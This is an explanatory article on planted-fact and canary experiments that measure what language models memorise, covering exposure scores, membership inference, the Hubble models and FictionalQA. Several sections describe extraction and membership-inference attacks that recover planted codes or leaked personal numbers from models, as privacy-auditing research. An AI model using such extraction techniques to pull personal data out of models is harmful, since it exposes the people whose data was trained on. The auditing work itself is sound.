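# Planting facts at random in training data to measure what language models learn and keep

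## What a planted-fact experiment is and why it is done

A planted-fact experiment measures what a language model learns from its training data. Researchers write texts whose content exists nowhere else, such as a random number or the history of an imaginary country, and randomly choose which of them to add to the data and how often. After training, they test the model on the texts they added and on comparable texts they left out. The difference between the results estimates how the added texts affected the model. Researchers use these experiments to study privacy leaks, copied book passages, benchmark questions that slip into training data and, more generally, how models learn facts.

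### Training a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. After "so long and thanks for", for example, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. A neural network computes the probabilities. It is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Current models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

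Training sets those numbers. The network receives a stretch of real text and produces probabilities for each next token. The training program then computes the loss, which Jurafsky and Martin define as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. From the loss the program computes a gradient, which shows for every parameter how a small change would raise or lower the loss, and it shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it:

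θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters after step t, Bₜ for the batch of texts processed at that step, and L for the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the shift. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, note that recent models usually go through their data only once. A text that appears once in the data therefore enters the calculation at only one step, and later steps, which process other texts, can strengthen or weaken its effect on the parameters. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to follow a change over time or to restart training from the middle with altered data.

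The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of −4.6 (all examples here use natural logarithms). If the log-probability rises after training, the sentence has become more predictable to the model, even if the model would never produce it unprompted. Many of the experiments measure this rise on a probe, a test prompt that checks for a particular planted item.

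Pretraining is the long initial phase of next-token prediction on web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, often to teach the model to follow instructions. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model family Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 45 billion in all training after pretraining and its specialised final stages, a ratio of about 130 to 1.

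### Why frequency does not reveal the cause

Suppose a model's training data contain 400 copies of the sentence "The capital of the Duchy of Veldan is Veldan City" and three copies of "The old bridge in Veldan City dates from 1743". (The duchy and all the figures are made up.) After training, the model gives the right capital a probability of 0.90 and the right date a probability of 0.02. The model seems to have learned the capital from 400 repetitions and almost nothing about the bridge from three.

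But the duchy's name reveals its capital, and railway timetables, football reports and a guide to the duke's palace may imply it without stating it. A second model, trained on the same data minus the 400 sentences, might still give the right capital a probability of 0.85. In that case the 400 copies raised the log-probability by only 0.06, and the first model's high probability for the capital came almost entirely from other text. A model trained without the three bridge sentences might give 1743 a probability of 0.001, which would mean those three sentences raised the log-probability by 3.0, about fifty times as much.

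Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. A capital city's prominence leads people to write about it often and also makes it easy to infer. Confounding is common in the records that AI developers work from. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sends harder questions to the larger of its two models, which lowers that model's average score and makes it look worse than the smaller one. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the problem in training data. Any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if its data contained only the second phrase.

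The problem shows up in real data too. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the accuracy of the models trained on it with that of the models that weren't. The difference was about 0.04 for each of two stock-option notices that were nearly identical apart from the company's name and the dates, so the models predicted these notices almost equally well whether or not they had trained on them. The difference was 0.65 for an announcement printed in capital letters.

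In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) started with passages that a model of 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce word for word although they were rare in its data. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt, and 17% followed a pattern such as a numbered list. Another 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording, so an exact search for the passage would miss those texts. Some passages were not memorised at all, since a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them could already produce them.

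What an observer of a finished model lacks is one half of a subtraction. Lesci and colleagues define memorisation as a causal effect, which for a text x amounts to this:

effect of x = (log-probability of x after training with x) − (log-probability of x after training without x)

Any one model was trained either with x or without it, so one of the two terms is always missing. Zhang and colleagues estimated both terms by retraining models of about 112 million parameters hundreds of times. Nobody could afford to do this for a model thousands of times larger.

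### How planting isolates the effect

Planting provides the missing term within a single training run. In the Veldan case, a researcher would invent 200 duchies, each with a bridge, and draw the date of every bridge at random. The researcher would then toss a coin for each duchy to decide whether its sentence goes into the training data. The sentences that go in are called planted items, and the number of copies of each is its dose. The rest are withheld items, with a dose of zero. After training, the researcher would compute the log-probability of the correct date for all 200 bridges and subtract the average for the withheld items from the average for the planted ones.

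Inventing the facts and tossing the coin serve different purposes. Because the dates are random, a model can't infer them from other texts, such as timetables or palace guides. Some dates will still be easier to guess than others, perhaps round years, but the coin toss tends to spread these evenly over both groups, especially when the pool is large. Random assignment also does this for real texts. In *Hubble*, a suite of open models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted real book passages as well as synthetic biographies. They could measure the effect of both because they chose the items, and how many times each appeared, at random.

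Testing the model before and after training, without the withheld items, would attribute too much of its improvement to the planted facts. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduced a dataset of realistic documents about made-up events, reported some results suggesting that the model relied more on general patterns in the fiction than on individual facts. A model that has only learned what imaginary duchies tend to be like will improve on all 200 bridges, planted and withheld. Subtracting the score on the withheld bridges from the score on the planted ones removes that shared improvement.

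### Three families of experiment

Researchers have used planting in three main ways, which differ in what they plant and at what stage of training.

A canary is a planted string, often random, that a model could learn only by training on it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) attached four-digit codes to emails in a rewriting task. There are only 10,000 such codes, so the researchers could compare the correct one with every alternative and detect memorization too weak to make the model output the code. Researchers mostly use canaries in privacy audits, reasoning that a model that outputs a planted code may also output a customer's card number. Schwarzschild and colleagues regard that inference as uncertain because their results changed with the way they presented the code.

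A planted fact is an invented statement about the world, added to training data to test whether the model can use it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining from checkpoints of the open model OLMo and inserted passages about subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. To measure the model's knowledge, they recorded the log-probability of key phrases after each training step. The log-probability rose at every insertion and fell again in between.

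Controlled fine-tuning adds invented material to a finished model in a short round of further training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained twenty invented facts one after another into Qwen3, an open model family. One fact concerned zorvathine, a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They measured learning against a floor and a ceiling instead of withheld items. Under lenient grading, the untouched model answered 4% of the questions correctly, and the same model with the fact in its prompt answered 91%. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the experiment can be repeated many times. The findings may not apply to pretraining, though, because Wei and colleagues point to evidence that memorisation works differently in the two stages. Controlled fine-tuning can also overlap with canary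 experiments. OpenAI's email codes, for example, were canaries planted during fine-tuning.

All of these start from a known cause and look for its effect. Attribution methods instead start from an output of a finished model and score the training documents by their estimated contribution to it. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients to estimate how the output would change if a given document had been left out of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, note that attribution methods traditionally required retraining tens to thousands of models, while newer ones work on large models without retraining. Attribution can be applied to anything a model produces, whereas planting can only test the effects of texts chosen beforehand. But attribution scores are estimates, and for ordinary training data there is usually no known answer to check them against.

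The method began as a privacy test. In their canary study, published in its final form in 2019, Carlini and colleagues tested whether text-completion systems would leak secrets from their training data, and Google applied the study's score to its email tool Smart Compose. In 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li used the method to study knowledge instead of leaks in *Physics of Language Models*, training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In 2024 Chang's and Huang's groups planted text partway through real pretraining runs. Each question still usually needed its own run until Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten experiments into one run of 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the data. The open suites of 2025 and 2026 spread the cost of training over more studies. For example, anyone can now run new tests on the Hubble models, which have up to 8 billion parameters and come with all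 their data and checkpoints.

### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) divides research on memory into work on verbatim memorisation (the literal reproduction of training text) and work on factual associations that a prompt can draw out without the original wording. A result about one is weak evidence about the other. For example, tests of the open model *Apertus* (2025) found that its recitation of book passages stayed at baseline however often the passages had appeared in training, which its developers attribute to a training loss that skips some tokens. This result does not show how much of the books' content the model learned.

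A model can also recite a fact correctly by copying it from the prompt. When OpenAI's researchers gave the model an email that contained the code, it learned to reproduce the code in its reply. Even after extensive repetition, it could not recall the code once they removed it from the prompt. When they instead hid the code from the model during training, so that it had to predict the code from the rest of the email, later recall could become reliable.

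Allen-Zhu and Li observe that a model might complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. If a model trained on the web answers correctly, that doesn't prove it knows the fact, because its training data may contain that very question. Questions about invented people are in the data only if the researchers put them there. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. When each person had a single biography in one wording, the models memorised the text but still mostly failed the questions. The next part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives the accuracy as 9.7%, compared with 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. Larger models and longer training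 did not fix the problem with single biographies, but mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%.

Chang and colleagues saw a milder form of the same gap during ordinary pretraining. Training on a planted passage raised the log-probability of its exact wording most, of a paraphrase less, and of a conclusion combining several of its sentences least. Planting paraphrases instead of identical copies almost closed the gap between exact wording and paraphrase.

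O'Neill and colleagues measured the difference between recalling a fact and using it by grading every answer twice. One question asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replied only that zorvathine melts below −10 °C passed the lenient grading but failed the strict one, which required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. After training on one statement repeated in two fixed formats, lenient scores exceeded strict ones by 26 to 28 percentage points. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Repeating the statement for longer kept recall high but did not consistently improve scores on the questions that required the model to use the fact.

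## What is planted and how its trace is measured

The test for a planted item depends on the kind of text. A random code has one correct form, so researchers can rank it against all the other codes they might have planted. An invented fact can be worded in many ways, and a good test uses some wordings that are not in the training data. A page from a real novel is partly predictable to any model trained on other novels, so researchers have to compare its score with those of withheld pages.

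### The exposure score

Carlini and colleagues built their score for canaries that combine a fixed phrase with a random part, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They planted one such sentence in a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Then they computed the probability that the model gave to each of the billion sentences of this form and sorted them from most to least probable. The canary's position in that list is its rank, and the exposure score puts the rank on a logarithmic scale:

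exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With nine digits, the first term is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 29.9. The planted number, 281265017, ranked first in the list. Since log₂(1) is zero, its exposure was 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. It would have been 1 halfway down the list and 0 in last place.

Each additional point of exposure halves the rank, so an attacker who tries the candidates in order of probability needs half as many guesses. If the model ranks the right number 1,000th, the attacker needs 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of 500 million without access to the model.

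Because the researchers drew the digits at random, a model that had learned nothing from the canary would be equally likely to rank it anywhere. The probability of an exposure of k or more would then be 2⁻ᵏ, or one in two for an exposure of 1 and about one in a thousand for 10. An exposure of 10 is strong evidence of memorisation if the researchers planted only one canary, but if they planted a thousand, about one would reach 10 by luck. The withheld items here are all the numbers the researchers could have planted but didn't, so one canary in one model is enough to produce a score.

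Ranking a billion strings is slow, and ranking every possible string is impossible for longer canaries. Researchers can instead rank the canary against a random sample. But if it ranks above all of a million sampled strings, they learn only that its exposure is probably at least about 20. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a skewed bell curve to the log-probabilities of the possible strings and used its tail to estimate how many were more likely than the canary. In the nine-digit case they could compare the curve with all billion strings, and it matched almost perfectly. Exposure estimated from the curve can exceed the maximum that exact ranking allows, which helps distinguish a canary that is only slightly more likely than the next string from one that is far more likely.

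Scores are comparable only between canaries with the same number of possible strings. Schwarzschild and colleagues used four-digit codes, which have 10,000 possibilities, so their maximum exposure was 13.3. A nine-digit canary with that score would rank only 100,000th among its possible strings. The same effect appeared when Carlini and colleagues scored real secrets in the publicly released emails of employees of Enron, an energy company. They recovered a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36. A card number has 16 digits, so its maximum exposure is about 53.

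A model can rank the canary first and still not output it. The model gave the sentence with 281265017 a probability of only about 1 in 25,000, which was 15 times that of the runner-up, 281265117. But after the words "The random number is", the most probable next digit was 0, so always picking the most probable digit would have given the wrong first digit. The researchers' search program, which extends the most probable partial strings first, found a fully memorised canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models with nine-digit canaries, extraction always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

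### Choosing a canary

Carlini and colleagues found that the fixed phrase in a canary made little difference to the results, but the random part mattered. One of their models memorised random digits more readily than random words. They recommended strings very unlike the training data for estimating the worst case, and more ordinary strings for the average case.

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda and colleagues designed unusual canaries by combining rare tokens into pairs that never occur in the training data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues compared these pairs with several alternatives. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the Enron emails. For each type, they prepared 6,000 canaries, used the first 60 tokens of each and planted a random half of the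 canaries.

Some canaries consisted of 60 tokens drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary, and others repeated one rare pair 30 times. A third type filled a template with a made-up person's name, age, address and phone number, and a fourth consisted of real Enron emails that were not otherwise in the training data. The researchers themselves proposed having a language model write the canaries. They asked Gemma for an internal email at an American energy company around 2000 and raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, Gemma wrote a plausible memo about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, the memo started normally and then broke down into unrelated words.

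Mitchell and colleagues scored each canary by subtracting its log-probability before fine-tuning from its log-probability afterwards. Their measure, μ, is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of the planted canaries exceeds that of the withheld ones, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. At a μ of 1.35, a tester could identify 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the withheld ones.

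Canaries generated at high temperatures gave the largest separation across doses. Purely random tokens did worse at doses below 30. In a harder test, the model had to produce the last 10 tokens of a canary given the first 50. Canaries generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 did best on this test, because a model is more likely to generate text that is not too random.

Unusual tokens leave a stronger trace partly because training raises the scores of unlikely tokens more. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.001. The unlikely token's log-probability can also rise further, by up to 6.9 compared with 0.1 for the likely token. Another reason is probably that little else in the data changes the model's predictions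 for rare tokens.

This advantage depends on how many parameters are trained. Mitchell and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On a Gemma model with one billion parameters and a very small added set, canaries written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 left the strongest trace, apparently because a model with so few trainable parameters can store an unusual email but not random tokens. With larger added sets, the best temperature rose to 1.5 and then to 2.0. When the researchers trained all the parameters, even random tokens raised μ to its ceiling.

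A badly chosen canary can therefore make an unsafe model look safe. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues added a small amount of noise to training, which reduces memorisation. Only their own model-generated canaries still gave a μ above 1.35, so a tester using any other type would have seen no cause for concern. Conversely, results from the high-temperature canaries overstate the risk to a typical email, because real Enron emails left a weaker trace.

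The trace can survive in text that the model generates. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails with each of their fine-tuned models, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those emails and tested the new copy for the original canaries. At a dose of 10 in the original data, canaries written at a temperature of 2.0 reached a μ of 2.50, compared with 1.45 for canaries that were real Enron emails and 0.61 for those made of random tokens. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the withheld canaries, the test identified 33% of the planted canaries written at 2.0. An older test, which only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the generated emails, identified 1.5%.

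### Three levels of probe for an invented fact

Chang and colleagues designed their probes to separate reciting a sentence from knowing the fact in it. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional people, places and institutions, and prepared 15 probes for each passage, five at each of three levels. Each probe is a sentence without its ending, and the researchers measured the log-probability that the model being tested gave to the missing words.

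The passage about the fortieth government of Mars describes the reforms of a prime minister called Zorgon and his deputy's diplomacy with the moon Deimos. These are shortened versions of its probes:

| Level | Sentence shown to the model | Missing ending |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Mars "underwent significant political reform under" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Paraphrase | Mars "experienced substantial political transformation during" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
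| Combination of sentences | The diplomatic initiative had a historic agreement with one of Mars' moons, "namely" | "Deimos" |

A model can pass the first level by reciting the passage. At the second level, almost every word before the ending differs from the passage, so recitation helps much less. For the third level, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write sentences that follow from several statements in the passage and share as few words with it as possible. They then had GPT-4 check these probes and discarded any that needed outside information.

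Some of the probes are easier to guess than this design suggests. The real Mars has two moons, so a model that never trained on the passage can narrow the ending to Deimos or Phobos. Another probe ends in "Ganymede and Callisto", real moons of Jupiter. Chang and colleagues measured the change in log-probability, which subtracts what the model could already guess. But an ending that is already probable has less room to rise, which could make the third level look harder to learn than it is. A few probes end in phrases such as "Mars' inhabitants", which test the wording more than any fact about the government. The researchers did not examine how the models would answer questions.

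### Learning the facts or the style

*FictionalQA* tests models with questions about invented facts. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 100 short premises for fictional events and expand each into a structured list of people, places and details. GPT-4o used each list to write news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and then wrote questions about every document. It also tried to answer each question with and without the document. The researchers kept only the questions it could not answer without the document for the multiple-choice tests.

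*FictionalQA* reports fine-tuning several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text. Training on the varied documents raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions most. Training on the lists, which state the facts most directly, raised it least, even though the loss on them fell almost to zero. The models had memorised the lists but gained little ability to answer questions from them. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies also found that varied wording made facts retrievable. But *FictionalQA* did not separate the effect of format from that of repetition. The training data contained only about 66 lists and many more documents, so each list came up far more often in the same number of training steps.

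They also tested whether the models had learned the facts at all. For this they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on documents about two-thirds of the events and withheld everything about the remaining third:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training data | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Withheld events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

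Training on web text alone did not raise accuracy, so the fiction must have caused the gains. But the model improved almost as much on events it had never trained on. With about 3,000 questions, a half-point difference between the two gains could easily be chance.

One question about a withheld event asked who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon". The options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Before training, the model ranked "tie" first. Afterwards it ranked "Thomas Bright" first, although its training data contained no document about the event. It may have learned only that the answer to a "who" question is a person's name. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of all the questions, usually as an obviously wrong answer. Other questions had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering"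 and "shared suffering and humanity".

The researchers could not determine what carried over from one set of events to the other. Shared names and words did not explain which withheld questions the model learned to answer. The researchers concluded that the models had learned mainly from general patterns in the fiction, and that the slightly higher accuracy on the trained events might reflect some learning of individual facts. The comparison between documents and lists may also measure more than knowledge of the facts, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from the documents, and a model trained on documents may have benefited from familiarity with their style.

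### Real texts at known doses

Real text lacks both a set of equally likely alternatives and an answer that exists nowhere else. But people who sue over copied books or doubt a benchmark score are worried about real text. Wei and colleagues planted book passages, Wikipedia articles, court cases, chats and benchmark questions in the training data of the Hubble models, inserting each item between 1 and 256 times, and withheld other items from the same sources.

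Their simplest measure compares planted and withheld texts by each text's average loss per token. Because it uses every token, it can detect small changes.

For short texts, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a headline, and planted one of each pair at random. After training, they checked which version had the lower loss. Models may give one version a higher probability because it is simpler, but the simpler version is the planted one in only about half of the pairs. A model that had learned nothing from the planted sentences would therefore have a lower loss on the planted version about half the time, and a rate reliably above 50% is an effect of training.

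Extraction tests whether the model can produce the text itself. The researchers give it the beginning of a planted item and compare its continuation with the original. For biographies, they varied how much of the text the attacker already had. When the attacker had most of the biography, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always succeeded at a dose of 16. They succeeded much less often when the attacker had only the person's name.

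The direction of a question can matter as much as the amount of context. The planted texts included chats in which each user had a made-up personality. When the researchers gave the model a username and ten possible personalities, it did little better than chance. When they gave it a personality and ten possible usernames, it chose correctly in up to 34% of cases at a dose of 64. The format can even reverse a result. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank to fill, as multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy on the same items in the fill-in format fell as the dose rose. They therefore treat the results of their basic tests as lower bounds on what the model learned, since a model that fails one test may pass another.

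Two measures can give different results on the same passages in the same model. At a dose of 4, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss was significantly lower on planted Wikipedia passages than on withheld ones, but a measure of verbatim memorisation showed no difference until a dose of 16. Both results can be right, because training can make a passage much more likely while leaving the model very unlikely to generate all of it. If training raises the probability of every token in a 50-token passage from 0.5 to 0.6, the log-probability of the passage rises by 9.1. But the probability that the model generates the whole passage is still only 0.6⁵⁰, or less than one in a hundred billion. In a copyright dispute, a publisher could cite the loss as evidence of memorisation, and the developer could reply that the model does not reproduce the passage. Wei and colleagues conclude that numerical measures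 are unlikely to be useful on their own in such debates.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a single text was in the training data. A tester computes a score for the text, such as its loss, and guesses "yes" if the score passes some threshold. Testers usually summarize the results with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen withheld one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

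Wei and colleagues ran four such tests on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows the AUC at each dose for the plain loss and for MinK%++, a score that focuses on the least expected tokens in a text. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Planted text | Score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
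| Passages from little-read books | Loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| | MinK%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Synthetic biographies | Loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | MinK%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| MMLU questions | Loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | MinK%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

The tests perform close to chance at one copy and almost perfectly at 64. In between, results depend on the score used. For MMLU questions planted 4 times, MinK%++ reaches 0.731 and the loss only 0.628. At 256 copies, the plain loss separates the groups completely, but MinK%++ makes some mistakes, which surprised the researchers.

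A single copy can have an effect even when the AUC is near 0.5. If the losses of planted and withheld passages follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.539 corresponds to a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. Passages differ so much in difficulty that a shift of this size is almost no help in telling whether any one of them was planted, but it would be detectable when averaged over several hundred planted and several hundred withheld passages. An author trying to find out whether a developer used one particular page therefore has a much harder task than a researcher measuring the average effect of a copy.

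Random planting also makes the test fair. An earlier benchmark, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as training data and later articles as unseen. Wei and colleagues cite later analyses in which researchers could tell the two groups apart from cues such as dates, without using any information about what the model had memorised. A method could therefore score well by recognising recent articles. Choosing which passages to plant at random removes systematic differences of this kind.

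### Unplanned copies and completions of unseen text

All these measurements require an accurate count of copies, and the training data may already contain some. If a book passage already appears 20 times in the data, planting it once brings the count to 21, while withholding it leaves the count at 20. Comparing the two cases still gives the effect of one additional copy, but a researcher who mistook this for the effect of the first copy would probably underestimate how much models learn from a single copy.

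Wei and colleagues searched their data for documents that matched a planted item and removed 7,540 of them, less than 0.002% of the total. They also dropped short items that might have many accidental matches, and took their Wikipedia passages from articles about events after the data's cutoff date. Such a search can still miss altered copies, such as the variants that Huang, Yang and Potts found.

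Invented texts can overlap. *FictionalQA* reports a suspicion that its documents shared more content across events than intended. If so, the model saw some of the withheld events' content during training, which could also explain why it improved on them.

Extraction has a further weakness, because a model may complete a text word for word without having trained on it. Liu and colleagues showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), which *FictionalQA* cites. An obvious pattern in the prompt can be enough. In an extreme case, a canary repeats one rare pair of tokens 30 times, and a model given the first 50 tokens only has to continue the repetition. Mitchell and colleagues therefore left such canaries out of their completion test.

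For the other canaries, they counted the planted ones that the model could complete and subtracted the number of withheld ones that it could complete. Endings that the model could guess from the statistics of language should be about equally common in both groups and so cancel out. *FictionalQA* made a similar check by asking its models for the last 50 tokens of each document. The models completed almost none of the documents before training, and almost none of the withheld documents at any point during it. They often completed the planted documents only after repeated training, so these completions are good evidence that the models had memorised the text.

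## Random assignment, insertion and estimation of the effect

The difference between planted and withheld items measures the effect of planting only if the planted items were chosen at random and the withheld items stayed out of the training data. Wei and colleagues designed the Hubble models to meet both conditions, but they describe one collection of texts for which the design failed.

### Building the pool and cleaning the data

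The Hubble pool covers three risks: copied books and articles, leaked personal details, and benchmark questions in training data. Wei and colleagues cut passages of 1,000 characters from free e-books, some with more than 5,000 downloads and some with fewer than 100. They also filled in a biography template for invented people. For each person, they drew a nationality from a database of real-world facts, chose a name, birthplace and university to suit it, and randomly generated a birth date and a 32-character identification code. Even Hubble models trained without the biographies sometimes guessed a person's nationality from the name, but a model has no way to guess the code.

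To find and remove existing copies from the training data, the researchers searched for the full text of items up to 40 tokens long. For longer items, they searched for stretches half as long as the item, starting at every quarter of its length. In a 200-token passage, these would be tokens 1 to 100, 51 to 150 and 101 to 200. The search would miss a document that quoted only 90 tokens of the passage.

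### Assigning doses and splicing in the text

Each item received a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 at random. Smaller collections used only 0, 1, 16 and 256. The groups were deliberately unequal in size. For every item with a dose of 256, there were about 2 with a dose of 64, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with 1 and 28 with 0. Only one item in 56 had the highest dose, but these items accounted for about half of all inserted copies.

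The small group of heavily repeated facts still gives fairly precise results. If a model answers about half of 1,000 planted questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If it answers 98 of 100 heavily repeated questions correctly, the margin is also about 3 points, because almost all the answers are correct. The large withheld group makes sense because every comparison uses it.

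Hubble models train on sequences of 2,048 tokens, each made of randomly ordered documents with a marker between them. To insert an item, Wei and colleagues picked a sequence at random, picked a gap between two of its documents and inserted the item there with a marker on each side. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens, keeping the item whole, so a dose of 16 means 16 complete copies. Ordinary documents can be split at the end of a sequence. No sequence contains more than one planted item.

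Wei and colleagues made about 818,000 insertions in total, averaging 98 tokens each. These altered 0.08% of the tokens in a training set of 100 billion and 0.016% in one of 500 billion. Because the insertions were short and scattered, they affected a larger share of the sequences, 1.67% and 0.34% respectively. The team kept the amount small because earlier experiments had found that a model can get significantly worse when repeated text exceeds 3% of its data. On general benchmarks, their models performed as well with the planted items as without them.

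### Eight models

Wei and colleagues trained eight main models in a 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and version of the data (perturbed or standard). The perturbed version contains the planted items, and the standard version is the same cleaned text without them. Comparing two models that differ in only one of these factors shows the effect of that factor. For example, the planted items and their doses are the same in both amounts of data, so comparing perturbed models of the same size shows that a dose has a weaker effect when there is more surrounding text.

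### Defining and estimating the effect

Frauen and colleagues recommend that developers describe such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible choice. For planted items, let Yᵢ(d) be the log-probability that the trained model would give to item i if the item had a dose of d. The average effect of dose d is

τ(d) = E[Yᵢ(d) − Yᵢ(0)]

where E stands for the average over the whole pool. Because a training run reveals only one outcome per item, researchers estimate the effect as in the Veldan example, by subtracting the average for withheld items from the average for items with dose d.

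An invented example shows how the estimate relates to the true effect. Six imaginary duchies each have a bridge with a random date. The table gives the log-probability of the correct date for each bridge at doses of 0 and 4, although a real researcher would see only the value at the assigned dose.

| Duchy | Outcome at dose 0 | Outcome at dose 4 | Effect | Assigned dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
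| B | −7.0 | −4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | −5.0 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | −8.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| E | −6.5 | −4.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| F | −5.5 | −4.5 | 1.0 | 4 |

The true average effect is 2.0. The researcher sees an average of −4.5 for the planted duchies, A, D and F, and −6.2 for the withheld ones. The estimated effect is therefore 1.7. It is too low partly because the draw planted the hardest date, D. Other draws would give estimates from 0.8 to 3.2, but the average over all 20 ways of choosing three duchies is exactly 2.0.

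The estimates vary less when there are more items. If outcomes within each group had a standard deviation of 1, then with 1,000 planted and 1,000 withheld items the estimate would usually be within 0.09 of the true effect. A researcher who instead chose by hand and always planted the easiest dates, here A, C and F, would get an estimate of 3.2 and would keep overestimating the effect no matter how many duchies they invented.

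### Comparing items and comparing runs

Hubble allows two different comparisons. Researchers can compare planted with withheld items inside one perturbed model, or they can compare the scores that the perturbed and standard models give to the same item. For planted items, the results are related as follows:

(planted items in perturbed model − same items in standard model) = (planted − withheld items, both in perturbed model) + (withheld items in perturbed model − similar items in standard model)

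The last term covers what the model learned from the planted texts in general. It was not zero for the Hubble biographies, because perturbed models had learned the template and so gave higher probabilities than standard models even to withheld biographies. A person who wants to know whether including her biography made it easier to extract can use the comparison within one run. A developer deciding whether to leave out the whole collection needs to compare runs, since leaving it out would also remove what the model learned from the template.

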